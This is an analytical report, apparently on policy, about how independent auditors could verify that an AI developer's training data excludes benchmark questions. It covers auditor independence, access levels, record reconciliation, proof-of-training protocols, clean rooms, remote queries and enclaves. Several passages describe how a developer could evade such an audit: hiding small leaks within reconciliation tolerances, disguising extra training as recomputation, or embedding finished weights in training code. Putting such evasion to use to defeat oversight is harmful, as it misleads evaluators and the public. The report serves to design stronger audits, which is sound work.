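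MLPerf, a family of benchmarks from the consortium MLCommons, measures how fast computer systems train and run AI models. Companies submit their results with code and logs, and review one another's submissions. The rules for MLPerf's inference benchmarks, which time models in use, also provide for up to two audits per round. A random draw selects one submission, and the review committee can add another. The draw picks a company first and then one of its submissions, so a company with many entries is no more likely to be audited than a company with one. The committee then appoints an auditor with no conflict of interest. The company must give the auditor the necessary software, documents and machine access under a nondisclosure agreement, and the auditor recommends whether the result should stand.

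The TPC system depends on certification because every vendor hires its own auditor. The MLPerf system does not let vendors choose their auditors, but it audits very few results. A contamination audit could combine a list of certified auditors with a random draw of models and benchmarks. Rivals can examine a TPC disclosure or MLPerf code but could not examine Arbor's corpus, so confidential back-checks would have to replace their scrutiny.

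### A first standard for AI evaluators

AI evaluators have started to write their own rules. In December 2025, eight organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum, and Transluce promised a new standard for independent evaluations in the launch notice, *AI Evaluator Forum*. Brundage and colleagues write that under this first standard, AEF-1, payment may not depend on the results, and evaluators must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. Evaluators must also be free to choose their methods, so that they don't merely confirm an approach the developer picked.

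The last requirement is hard to reconcile with agreed-upon procedures, because the auditor has to follow steps that the client has accepted. The benchmark's designers or a standards body should write or at least approve those steps, to keep Arbor from choosing a weak match rule.

AEF-1 is voluntary, and its authors come from the field it covers. Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants a stricter and more detailed successor. Some staff at AVERI, a research institute that promotes AI auditing, helped write AEF-1. Brundage also discloses AVERI's ties to AI developers, which lets readers take them into account but doesn't remove them. AVERI's donors include current and former employees of leading developers, and Anthropic, OpenAI and three other companies have offered it free use of their models.

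Official requirements are at an early stage. In its *Call for participants* (2026), the European Commission invited experts to a workshop on how independent and qualified outside evaluators should be. The workshop concerns models that pose systemic risks, and evaluators who test for those risks may not know how to search training data.

### Who could do the work

Five kinds of organisation are plausible candidates:

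| Candidate | Relevant skill | Main conflict | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting and assessment firms | Handling evidence, confidentiality and formal reports | Consulting and other business with developers | Many staff, few of them experts on training data |
| AI evaluation groups | Testing advanced models | Need for continued access | Usually a few dozen staff |
| Benchmark makers | Knowing the questions and their sources | Funding from developers and a stake in the benchmark's reputation | Usually small teams |
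| Academics | Building search tools and contamination tests | Grants, computing credits and future jobs | Scattered, with other duties |
| Government institutes | Technical testing and handling sensitive information | Political pressure | Varies widely by country |

Accounting firms already follow the standards for assurance work and could hire specialists, but their other business may rule some of them out. PwC, for example, agreed in 2024 to resell OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise. Under rules like the SEC's, that relationship would probably disqualify it from auditing OpenAI.

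Evaluation groups understand the technology better, but they are small and have other priorities. METR describes its purpose as finding out whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, which has little to do with leaked test questions. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and that Apollo Research, another evaluation group, had 15 to 20. They also estimated that specialised organisations and government institutes together had only a few hundred people working full-time on the safety of the most advanced models. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, so some of the people calling for audits could gain work from them. Even where the law requires an audit, auditors may be hard to find. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the state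 as requiring work from a profession that does not yet exist.

Government institutes don't need developers' fees. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, although its US counterpart is much smaller. But a government may be a developer's customer or want its own country's companies to succeed. Public bodies can also run their own hidden tests. The US standards agency NIST has launched a programme that tests models on blind data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

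Benchmark makers are best placed to recognise a leaked question, but they can have close ties to developers. In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. The next month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only around then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. It later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to the problems and solutions, apart from a set of 50 whose solutions Epoch was holding back. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role.

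Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch should have been more open and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors about the partnership. Besiroglu said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing it until around o3's launch, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that the score was genuine but could not vouch for it until Epoch had run its own evaluation. An OpenAI researcher said that the company had not trained on FrontierMath or anything derived from it, and had downloaded the problems only long after finalising o3's training data.

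When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. This doesn't show that OpenAI had trained on the problems, because the released model, the computing power and the set of problems all differed from those in the original test. An auditor could have checked OpenAI's account more directly by comparing the download records with the date the training data was fixed, then searching the corpus for the problems. Epoch would have been a poor choice of auditor because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and a finding of contamination would have embarrassed Epoch as well.

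No candidate is strong in every respect, but several can share the work, and Brundage and colleagues recommend subcontracting or consortia where one organisation lacks the necessary skills. An assurance firm that does no other business with Arbor could lead its audit and sign the report, while specialists from an evaluation group ran the search. FieldTest's designers could supply the questions and a list of their sources without having any say in the result. Academics could rerun part of the search, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Arbor could fund all of this voluntarily if it let someone else choose the firm and set the fee.

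## What the auditor must see, and how missing data could be noticed

Arbor and its auditor must agree on what the auditor will see. Arbor's assertion about FieldTest covers every stage of training, so the auditor needs data from all of them. The auditor also needs some reason to believe that Arbor has handed over all the data it trained on. Auditors call this completeness, and establishing it is the hardest part of the job.

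### Where test questions get in

Leaked questions usually make up a tiny share of a pretraining corpus. *FLUX* (2026), which presents a pretraining dataset, reports a search of about 62 million documents for questions from nine benchmarks. It found matches in 243 documents, or about four in a million. Even a few documents can expose many questions. The 117 that matched MMLU together contained 322 of its items.

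Many developers follow this with midtraining, a shorter stage of training on selected data, often rich in mathematics, code and worked questions. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes a decontamination effort that focused on midtraining because earlier research suggested that models memorise most strongly near the end of training.

Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, measured how the effect of leaked test items fades as training continues. They trained four small models on a further 25 billion tokens and put five copies of the test items from two benchmarks, one in maths and one in programming, into the first 2 billion. Scores rose sharply and then fell, and by the end the inflation could be close to zero. The largest model had only 4 billion parameters, so the effect may differ in bigger ones. Still, an auditor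 who finds a match should also find out when in training it was used.

The contents of the fine-tuning corpus look far more like a test:

- Instruction examples pair a request with a good answer, so a leaked item brings its solution along.
- In preference data, which ranks pairs of answers, the preferred answer to a benchmark question may well be the correct one.
- In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times and earns a reward when its answer passes a check. It could practise a leaked problem hundreds of times. The solution may sit in the checking program and never appear in the text, so the auditor has to search those programs too.

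*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's report on two open models, shows how much contamination can turn up at these stages. NVIDIA compared its fine-tuning data with 30 benchmarks and removed 14,793 instruction examples and 5,878 reinforcement-learning samples. These were about 0.09% of the data, but they matched 1,808 questions from 22 of the benchmarks, or 6% of all the questions. The 0.09% is more than 200 times the share in FLUX, although NVIDIA also looked for reworded and translated copies, which the FLUX search was not designed to catch.

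Leaks can also cluster in one source. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports that a check of 12,999 training prompts against five benchmarks found 27 matches, all from the same public dataset. An auditor who saw every source except that one would have found no matches.

Synthetic data can introduce test items memorised by the model that generated it, at any stage of training. If Arbor paid to use another company's model to write maths problems, the output could include FieldTest questions even if nobody at Arbor had handled the benchmark. The auditor therefore needs to know which models generated the data and what instructions they were given.

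A benchmark can influence a model without entering the corpus. Developers use benchmarks to monitor training and to choose between checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. If Arbor saved 20 checkpoints and released the one with the best FieldTest score, it would have fitted the model slightly to the test, and even a perfect search of the data would not detect this. Arbor's assertion doesn't cover this kind of influence, and a clean search isn't evidence against it.

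### What each kind of access can show

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes access to a model from access to information about how the developer made it. Black-box access covers only the model's inputs and outputs, while white-box access adds its internal workings, including its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, code, documentation, training settings and the results of internal tests. In the paper's comparison, even full white-box access does not let an auditor evaluate the training data, so an auditor with all of Arbor 2.0's weights might still not know what Arbor trained it on.

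In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues are more sceptical about training data. They argue that it would not show, for example, that a hiring system discriminates, because the same data can produce a fair system or an unfair one depending on how the developer uses it. They do think it reveals whether a developer cleaned its data with care. Their objection has little force against Arbor's assertion, which is about the data itself. But readers will probably ask next how much a leak raised the score. The objection applies fully to that question, so the auditor would have to test the model as well.

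Outside-the-box access comes in several depths, roughly from the least intrusive to the most:

| Access | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and interviews | What Arbor says it did, and whether its staff agree | Whether it happened |
| Summary statistics | The size, sources and dates of the data | Whether any given question is in it |
| Search queries | Whether the searched files contain a given text | Copies that the query misses, and files outside the search |
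| Random samples | What most of the data is like | Rare items |
| Full reading by software | Every match under any rule the auditor chooses | Whether files are missing |
| Pipeline code and logs | Which filters ran, and which files reached the model | Whether the logs are genuine |
| Checkpoints | Whether the model developed as the declared data would predict | Small additions |

Random samples are poorly suited to finding contamination. An auditor who drew 100,000 documents at random from FLUX would have only about a one-in-three chance of including any of the 243 contaminated ones. Samples are more useful for checking a developer's description of its data, such as whether a folder labelled "news" contains news.

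Search queries are much better at finding rare text, and Arbor could run them without showing the auditor any documents. But the auditor would see only what the queries return. An auditor with full access, whether in a locked room or on isolated hardware, could look at passages that nearly matched, notice that a vendor had replaced all the names in the questions, and change the search.

Code and logs might show how Arbor prepared its training data. For example, they might show that Arbor ran its decontamination filter in March and added another dataset in May, or that the filter crashed halfway through and nobody restarted it. Cen and colleagues expect an auditor to come across the most trade secrets in the training procedure, so Arbor may resist a request for code and logs more than a request for data.

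The shallower kinds of access are still useful when the auditor has the deeper ones. Casper and colleagues point out that details of a developer's methods can reveal shortcuts, and that internal test results let auditors focus on what the developer did not examine. If Arbor's engineers had already searched the pretraining corpus thoroughly, the auditor could rerun part of that search and spend more time on the fine-tuning data.

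### Four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues link the confidence an audit can justify to the depth of the auditor's access. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) apply to audits of whole companies but also specify what an auditor sees of the training data.

At AAL-1, a small team spends a few weeks to a few months on one system. The team takes most of the company's statements at face value, and the only information it receives about training is attestations, which are formal statements about what the company did. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000.

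An AAL-2 audit lasts months and might cost $1 million or more. The auditors interview staff from several departments and see subsets of the training data, samples of the training logs and records of how the company divided its computing power. They can detect negligence, but they have to assume that their samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them.

Auditors first see the training data as a whole at AAL-3. They work with the company for several years, may examine any system or process, and get detailed logs and computing records. They can expect to detect most concealment, though not extremely sophisticated deception. AAL-4 is meant to catch that as well, with tamper-evident logs, hardware tests, unannounced inspections and several independent teams. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible at that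 time. They thought that with heavy investment AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

AAL-1 is the recommended minimum for advanced AI, and AAL-2 is the recommended near-term goal for the leading companies, so an audit at either level would not include the full corpus. But a contamination audit concerns one narrow claim and doesn't have to match a single level. Arbor could let the auditor search its entire corpus, and the auditor could take Arbor's word that nothing was missing. Such an audit would be good at catching honest mistakes, such as a filter that missed 40 questions, but would offer little protection against a developer that withheld incriminating files.

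### Reconciling the records

Financial auditors face a similar problem with debts that a company has left out of its books. They can't find the missing debts by studying the recorded ones, so they start from outside evidence, such as suppliers' invoices, and check that each item appears in the books. Arbor's auditor could do the same with contracts for licensed data, payments to the people who write examples, and the records of Arbor's web crawler. Arbor would need to explain an invoice for 200,000 exam questions with no matching file.

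The auditor could then compare four kinds of internal record:

1. The file list gives the name, size and token count of every file in the corpus, along with its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. The data-loader logs come from the program that feeds text to the model, and record which documents went into each update of the weights. Every document in the logs should belong to a file on the list.
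3. The token count should equal the number of tokens per update multiplied by the number of updates. If the model read some files twice, the auditor has to count them twice.
4. The computing records show how many chips ran and for how long, which limits how much text the model could have processed.

The first three should agree almost exactly, because they describe the same files. But Arbor produces all of them, and a developer that wanted to hide a dataset could delete it from all three. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a training ledger in which each entry includes a hash of the one before. This makes later tampering visible, but it can't show that an entry was true when the developer wrote it.

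A cryptographic commitment is a short code that ties a developer to one set of data without revealing anything about it, as Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*. If Arbor published one for its corpus before training, it could not swap the files afterwards, but the commitment alone would not prove that the model had trained on those files and no others.

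Computing records are harder to fake because they can be checked against electricity meters and cloud bills, but they are also much less precise. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token. If Arbor 2.0 has 100 billion parameters, its 15 trillion pretraining tokens required about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. On chips that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at 40% of that speed, this takes 6.25 million chip-hours. If the chips ran at 44%, they could have processed 16.5 trillion tokens in the same time, including 1.5 trillion undeclared ones.

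Errors of this size are realistic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says that the share of a chip's capacity in use can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, the hardware and the software. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. Because this repetition adds operations beyond those the declared work requires, a dishonest developer could pass off hidden training as repetition.

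Even if we generously assume that Arbor's auditor could reconcile all the records to within 0.1%, that tolerance is 15 billion tokens for the pretraining corpus. One copy of FieldTest has about 200,000 tokens, so a hundred copies come to 20 million, or about 0.00013% of the corpus. The tolerance is 750 times that amount. Arbor could train on 75,000 copies of the benchmark before the discrepancy exceeded the tolerance. If it also left out the same amount of ordinary text, the totals would match exactly.

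Reconciliation can therefore reveal a large missing dataset but not a small leak. If Arbor had withheld a 50-billion-token collection of exam papers, the auditor would notice a gap of about 0.33%.

Missing data would be easier to notice in the fine-tuning corpus. It has 5 million examples, so a 0.1% tolerance is only 5,000 examples, or five copies of FieldTest. The corpus is also small enough that the auditor could insist on an exact count. This is a good reason to reconcile each stage separately, since a gap that matters in fine-tuning would be too small to notice in a total dominated by web pages.

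Baker and colleagues suggest another check, which they call data tracing. The auditor picks documents at random and asks the developer to show where each came from, for example by giving its position in a public dataset or producing the program that generated it. This tests whether the declared data is genuine. It would expose filler text that Arbor had added to make the totals balance, but not documents that Arbor never declared.

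### The 2023 proof-of-training-data protocol

All these checks compare records with other records. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed an early way of comparing the records with the model itself. Their protocol uses the fact that a model briefly becomes unusually good at predicting text it has just read. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer hashes every item in the corpus and combines the hashes with a small random number to produce a seed. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order in which it will read the data. If the developer changed one character anywhere in the corpus, the seed would change, and the order with it.
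2. The developer trains the model and saves checkpoints along the way. It then gives the auditor a transcript containing the data, the code, the settings and all the checkpoints.
3. The auditor confirms that the last checkpoint is the model in question, recalculates the seed from the data and checks that the starting weights match.
4. For each segment of training between two checkpoints, the auditor takes about 1% of the text that the model supposedly read and tests whether the model got better at predicting it by the end of the segment.
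5. The auditor marks a segment as suspicious if that improvement is missing, if the weights moved unusually far, or if performance on text held out of training suddenly changed. A few randomly chosen segments go on the list as well.
6. The auditor repeats the training for every segment on the list and checks that the resulting weights are close to the reported ones. They won't be identical, because the hardware introduces small random differences.

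The test in step 4 relies on a simple measure. A model's loss on a text is a number that is higher when the model predicts the text badly. For a text d and a checkpoint W,

memorisation(d, W) = average loss of W on held-out text − loss of W on d

If the model was trained on d during a segment, this value should jump between the checkpoints before and after that segment. Choi and colleagues put the compute for the new tests at 1.3% of that used for the original training, excluding the repeated training in step 6. Their main experiment had 18 segments, so repeating just one would add about 5.6%.

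The protocol requires the developer to trust the auditor with its data, code and weights, and the auditor needs hardware that can reproduce parts of the run. The developer must also know all the data before training starts, because the seed depends on it. This rules out reinforcement learning, where the model's own attempts become training data. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol is a set of practical tests with no mathematical guarantee.

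They tried it on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, and on published checkpoints of models with up to 1 billion parameters. It detected several kinds of fraud. When they joined the records of two separate training runs, the weights jumped at the join, and the model showed no sign of having memorised the text it had supposedly been trained on before that point. When they smoothed over the jump with invented checkpoints, those failed the memorisation test. The same test revealed when a developer had skipped some of the data it claimed to have used, even if only 5% of a segment.

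The protocol is weakest at detecting undeclared additions, which are the case that matters for contamination. The memorisation test can't detect them because the auditor doesn't know which text to test. In the experiments, adding 5% of programming code to one segment moved the weights far enough to look suspicious, and repeating the segment confirmed the fraud. But that addition was about 0.28% of the whole run, and a hundred copies of FieldTest would be a share of Arbor's pretraining about 2,000 times smaller. Choi and colleagues say that the protocol would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, and that an affordable check is almost certain to miss a change to only a few items. The memorisation signal also got weaker towards the end of training, when leaked benchmark data is likely to raise the score most.

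### What has followed

Later work by Baker and colleagues describes another way to cheat. A developer could submit training code that ignores the data and copies out finished weights hidden in the code itself. Rerunning that code would reproduce the reported result perfectly. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring the code to have the normal structure of a training program, along with other limits on what a transcript may contain. They also note that researchers have done few experiments on methods of this kind.

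The system in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) is designed to detect undeclared additions. It makes a record at every update, containing a fingerprint of the weights before and after and a hash of the data. If the developer ran an extra update between two records, the final fingerprint in the first would not match the initial fingerprint in the second. If the developer recorded one batch of data but trained on another, replaying that update would reveal the discrepancy. The system replays a random 1% of updates. An auditor could also check whether a particular piece of text was in the recorded data.

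In tests on models with between 100 million and 2 billion parameters, the system reliably caught added data that the 2023 protocol missed. On models trained across several chips, it lengthened training by at most 19% and increased memory use by at most 11%. However, those tests spread the added data evenly through training, which makes it easier to catch. If each update has an independent 1% chance of being replayed, the auditor has about a 95% chance of replaying at least one affected update when a leak is spread over 300. If Arbor processes 15 million tokens per update, a hundred copies of FieldTest would fit into two updates, and the chance of catching them would be about 2%. The auditor could replay more updates, but that would take more computation. The recording program also runs on the developer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma have to assume that the developer can't tamper with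 it.

Other researchers are working on zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a design called ZkAudit, in which the developer proves that training on certain data produced certain weights. Auditors can later ask for the result of any calculation on that data, which could include the number of FieldTest questions with a match. These proofs would suit a developer that wants to keep its data private, but Liu and Sharma consider them too slow for practical use on large models.

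*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a type of proof that takes less computation, and the amount does not grow with the length of training. It certifies only how well a model does on inputs the auditor picks. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which presents a proof of that type, warns against treating it as a general guarantee of where a model came from.

Even with a perfect proof of training, the auditor would still have to search the data. Luck and colleagues showed this by training models honestly on data that they had forged to suit a known test, so a proof of correct training would have been valid. One model could pass an audit with more than 99% accuracy on the test while getting less than 30% on new questions of the same kind.

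Proving that a model did not train on something is harder still. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed this as an unsolved problem. Liu and Sharma offer a partial solution, but it only works if developers record every update from the start, so it doesn't help with existing models.

### Deleted data and whistleblowers

Some of the data may be gone by the time the auditor arrives. Arbor might have deleted files because a licence expired, a user asked it to, or storage was expensive. It may never have saved most of the model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Missing data has led to disputes in copyright lawsuits, where the two sides have more reason to suspect each other than Arbor and its auditor do.

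If the lost files came from a public archive and Arbor kept their hashes, the auditor could download the archive again, repeat Arbor's processing and check whether the hashes match. For private data, the auditor can usually establish only what Arbor deleted, when and why. Even a small gap can matter, because a single file of 1,000 examples could hold all of FieldTest. Unless other evidence fills the gap, the auditor has to report it as a scope limitation in the opinion. A developer that expects an audit can avoid much of this problem by having the auditor search each dataset for existing benchmarks before the developer deletes it.

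Employees may know about data that no longer appears in any record. Baker and colleagues note that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of staff, and suggest that interviewers ask people to check the parts of a declaration that relate to their own work. Arbor's auditor could ask each data engineer separately which datasets they had prepared and compare the answers with the file list. This could reveal a missing dataset without any engineer having to accuse anyone.

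Someone who wants to report wrongdoing needs protection and perhaps a reward. Baker and colleagues propose sending relevant employees on routine visits to the auditor, all of the same length, so that a whistleblower would not stand out. They also cite the SEC, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines their tips help produce and paid out about $600 million in 2023. Brundage and colleagues include bounties at AAL-4 for reports of theft or undeclared computing power. A bounty for reports of undeclared training data would be a natural addition, provided the auditor could confirm a report before anyone paid for it.

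A developer could still restrict the secret to a few loyal people, and hiding a 1,000-question file takes far fewer accomplices than hiding a whole training run. Employees also can't report a leak none of them has noticed, such as a copy of FieldTest buried in a vendor's data. But the auditor's search has a good chance of finding that kind of accidental leak, because Arbor would have no reason to withhold the file.

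## Letting auditors search the data without taking it away

Arbor would almost certainly refuse to send an auditor a copy of its corpus, the simplest way to allow a search, because it would then lose control of the data. The auditor may also have secrets that Arbor should not see. Both sides therefore need an arrangement that gives the auditor an answer and reveals little else.

### What each side needs to protect

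Arbor's rivals could learn a lot from its choice of sources, their proportions and the filters it applied. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) assess the risks of giving outside evaluators different kinds of access to an AI company's systems. They wrote the framework for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, with Google's support and input from 39 experts. For access to training data, they rate the risk of accidental exposure as high, along with the risk that somebody learns enough about the data and methods to build a similar model. They call their ratings indicative and expect them to change as evidence comes in.

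Hurel and colleagues cite a Business Insider report that one of Anthropic's contractors had accidentally exposed a folder to the public that contained guidance on which websites to use for fine-tuning Anthropic's models. There is no evidence that anyone misused it.

The corpus also holds personal data, such as users' conversations and names that appear on web pages, and privacy law may restrict whom Arbor can show it to. An auditor looking for test questions could also come across pirated books, and a publisher suing Arbor could then demand the auditor's notes.

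The auditor mainly needs to protect test items that nobody has published. Evaluators often give such items away just by using them. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of papers that had tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The survey estimated that researchers had sent OpenAI 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks without any guarantee that the company would not train on them. An auditor who loaded a hidden test set onto Arbor's computers to search for leaks could expose it in the same way.

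The auditor may also want to keep some of its methods private. Arbor's match rule is public, but the auditor might plan extra checks for reworded questions. A dishonest developer that knew about these checks could remove the reworded questions beforehand. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements protect evaluators' secrets poorly, which makes the evaluators' results and independence harder to trust.

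### Structured access and structured transparency

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, describes a way for developers to let people use an AI model without giving them a copy. The developer controls how users interact with the model, which limits what they can do with it and prevents them from getting around those limits by modifying or copying it. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens only certain rooms in a building. In OpenAI's early release of GPT-3, for example, approved customers could send the model prompts but could not download it.

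Shevlane wanted to prevent people from misusing models and did not discuss audits of training data, but two of the arguments also apply to a corpus. An owner cannot take information back after sharing it, and the recipient can pass it on. In February 2023, for example, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. In a contamination audit, structured access would let the auditor run predefined queries on the corpus without receiving a copy.

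A related idea, structured transparency, fits the audit even more closely, because the auditor needs the data only to learn a fact. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) defines it as enforcing agreed rules about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with the knowledge. The paper's example is a bomb-sniffing dog, which lets a guard learn that a bag is safe without seeing what is in it.

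Sharing private data with an auditor raises three problems. The copy problem is that the owner loses control of data once it is shared. The bundling problem is that people often have to reveal much more than the relevant fact. For example, a driving licence used to prove someone's age also shows their address. Arbor would face this problem if it had to open its whole corpus to prove something about 1,000 questions. A trusted intermediary can solve both problems but creates a third, recursive oversight, because somebody then has to watch the intermediary.

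Trask and colleagues divide structured transparency into five components, which make a useful checklist for an audit:

| Component | General meaning | What it would mean for Arbor |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Others can process information without seeing it | The auditor's program searches the corpus, but no outsider reads it |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work back from the result to the data | The auditor receives a count of matched questions without the surrounding documents |
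| Input verification | The recipient can check where the information came from | The auditor can tell that Arbor trained on these files |
| Output verification | The recipient can check how the result was produced | The auditor can tell that the search ran as written |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the agreed rules alone | Arbor can't alter the search, and the auditor can't ask for more data |

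Privacy and verification tend to conflict because people usually check information by looking at it. Trask and colleagues argue that newer technology can ease this conflict. An outside auditor could run targeted tests and confirm that they ran correctly, while learning nothing but the results. Of the five components in their framework, input verification is the hardest in a contamination audit, because it includes checking that no training data has been left out.

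### Working on the developer's premises

The lowest-tech arrangement is a nondisclosure agreement and a locked room, similar to the secure rooms that courts have ordered in copyright cases. Arbor vets the auditor's staff and provides a computer that can read the corpus but has no internet connection. The auditors leave their phones outside, run their search program, read the passages it finds and write notes. Before the notes leave the building, Arbor checks them for secrets.

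This arrangement gives auditors the most freedom, because they can rewrite the search and run it again the same afternoon. But it offers almost no technical protection to either side. Arbor has to trust the auditors not to memorise or smuggle out anything valuable, because the agreement only lets it sue them afterwards. The auditors have to trust that Arbor's computer isn't recording their hidden questions or searching a cleaned copy of the corpus.

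The cost of on-site work is mostly staff time, and it rises with every developer and every repeat visit. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) say that on-site work is the preferred format for evaluating general-purpose models but is not currently feasible. A contamination audit is narrower than the evaluations they discuss, so a small team could probably do it on site.

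The most likely failure is a dispute over the notes. Suppose the auditors find 14 matched questions and Arbor's lawyers decide that the matching passages are confidential. The auditors could still report the number, but if Arbor later denied it, they would have no evidence to show anyone.

### Clean rooms and clean teams

Companies that plan to merge have a similar problem. Competition law still treats them as rivals, so they can't freely exchange prices or customer lists. They often appoint a clean team, usually outside advisers, to study both companies' figures and pass on only totals. A data clean room works similarly. Two companies load their data into a computing environment that releases only the results they have agreed on.

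Arbor and its auditor could combine a clean room with a clean team. A neutral host would run the clean room, Arbor would load the corpus and the auditor would load the test questions. The clean team, drawn from the auditor's staff, would read the possible matches. Other staff at the auditor who also work for other developers would see only the team's findings. Rajore and colleagues describe a comparable arrangement for testing models, in which a trusted third party receives both the model and the benchmark unencrypted and runs the evaluation.

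This keeps the auditor's questions hidden from Arbor and reduces the number of people who see Arbor's data. However, both sides have to trust the host, who can see everything, so the recursive oversight problem returns. The host is also an attractive target for attackers, because one break-in could expose both the corpus and the hidden test.

Restrictions on staff may be a bigger problem than the host's fee. Only a handful of people are qualified to do this work, so the field could quickly run short if members of the clean team had to stay away from other developers' audits for a year. A more ordinary problem is that the person who signs the report has never seen the evidence, and would have little chance of noticing if the clean team misjudged 20 reworded questions.

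### Remote queries

Remote queries let an auditor search the corpus from outside while the data stays with its owner. The nonprofit OpenMined makes PySyft, an open-source software library for this purpose. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes the basic routine, in which a researcher proposes a question, the owner approves it, and the researcher receives the answer without learning anything else about the owner's systems.

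OpenMined tried this with EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, on a private training dataset. This trial is the closest published precedent for the search that Arbor's auditor would run. EleutherAI hosted more than 200,000 documents from two public datasets, Falcon-RefinedWeb and OpenOrca, and a non-public collection supplied by the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). That collection had a lot of material on certain biological agents. The evaluator had to find out whether the data contained information about three of them: the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, influenza viruses and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). These fairly harmless agents stood in for more dangerous pathogens.

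OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* sets out the procedure:

1. The evaluator studied mock data, which had the same structure as the real dataset but invented contents.
2. Using the mock data as a guide, the evaluator wrote a search program and tested that it ran properly.
3. The evaluator submitted the program to EleutherAI, which could approve it or ask for changes.
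4. After approval, the program ran on the real data.
5. EleutherAI inspected the results and released a summary to the evaluator, without the documents.

The program used TF-IDF, a standard keyword method that ranks a document higher when a search term appears often in it but in few other documents. It flagged roughly 60 documents, and no search returned more than 0.03% of the collection. The project partners knew which documents contained the material, so they could measure the search's precision (the share of returned documents that were relevant) and recall (the share of relevant documents that were returned).

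| Search term | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| RSV | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Subtilis | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The search for "subtilis" did best, probably because people write the name in fewer ways. About nine in ten of the documents returned for "RSV" were irrelevant, and the search for "influenza" missed 43% of the relevant ones. Many of the missed documents were about products and reagents. OpenMined points out that the aim was to learn whether the material was present, and the search was good enough for that.

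Arbor's assertion depends on a count, so the same recall would be a bigger problem. If a search with a recall of 0.57 found eight leaked FieldTest questions, the true number would probably be about 14, which is above Arbor's limit of 10. The demonstration searched for biological terms, not test items, so these figures don't predict how well a contamination search would work, but they show why the auditor has to test the search on known data first. OpenMined reaches the same conclusion, because an evaluator can hardly measure performance on data that nobody outside can see.

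Remote queries suit the developer very well because Arbor keeps the data, reads every line of the auditor's code and checks the results before releasing them. The queries are also cheap, since the software is free and the main expense is staff time for Arbor's reviews. But Arbor must approve each change to the search, so a change that an auditor could make within an hour on site might take days.

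The auditor gets much less protection. Arbor would see the test questions in the code, which doesn't matter for a published benchmark but would ruin a hidden one. Arbor could also run the program on a different dataset or change the output without the auditor being able to tell. OpenMined lists this as an unsolved problem and says evaluators need strong evidence that the evaluation ran as specified and on the promised data. Nobody had a reason to cheat in the demonstration, but the most damaging failure in a real audit would be for Arbor to remove the test questions from its files beforehand and get a clean result.

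### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave can remove part of that doubt. It is isolated hardware that runs only agreed code, proves which code ran and hides the data from whoever operates the machine. In a contamination audit, it might work as follows:

1. Arbor and the auditor agree on the search program and on what it may release.
2. One of them starts an enclave, preferably in the data centre of a cloud company that has no stake in the result.
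3. The chip makes a hash of all the software running in the enclave and signs it with a secret key that dates from its manufacture. This step is called attestation. Each side checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects.
4. Arbor sends the corpus and the auditor sends the test questions, both encrypted so that only this enclave can read them.
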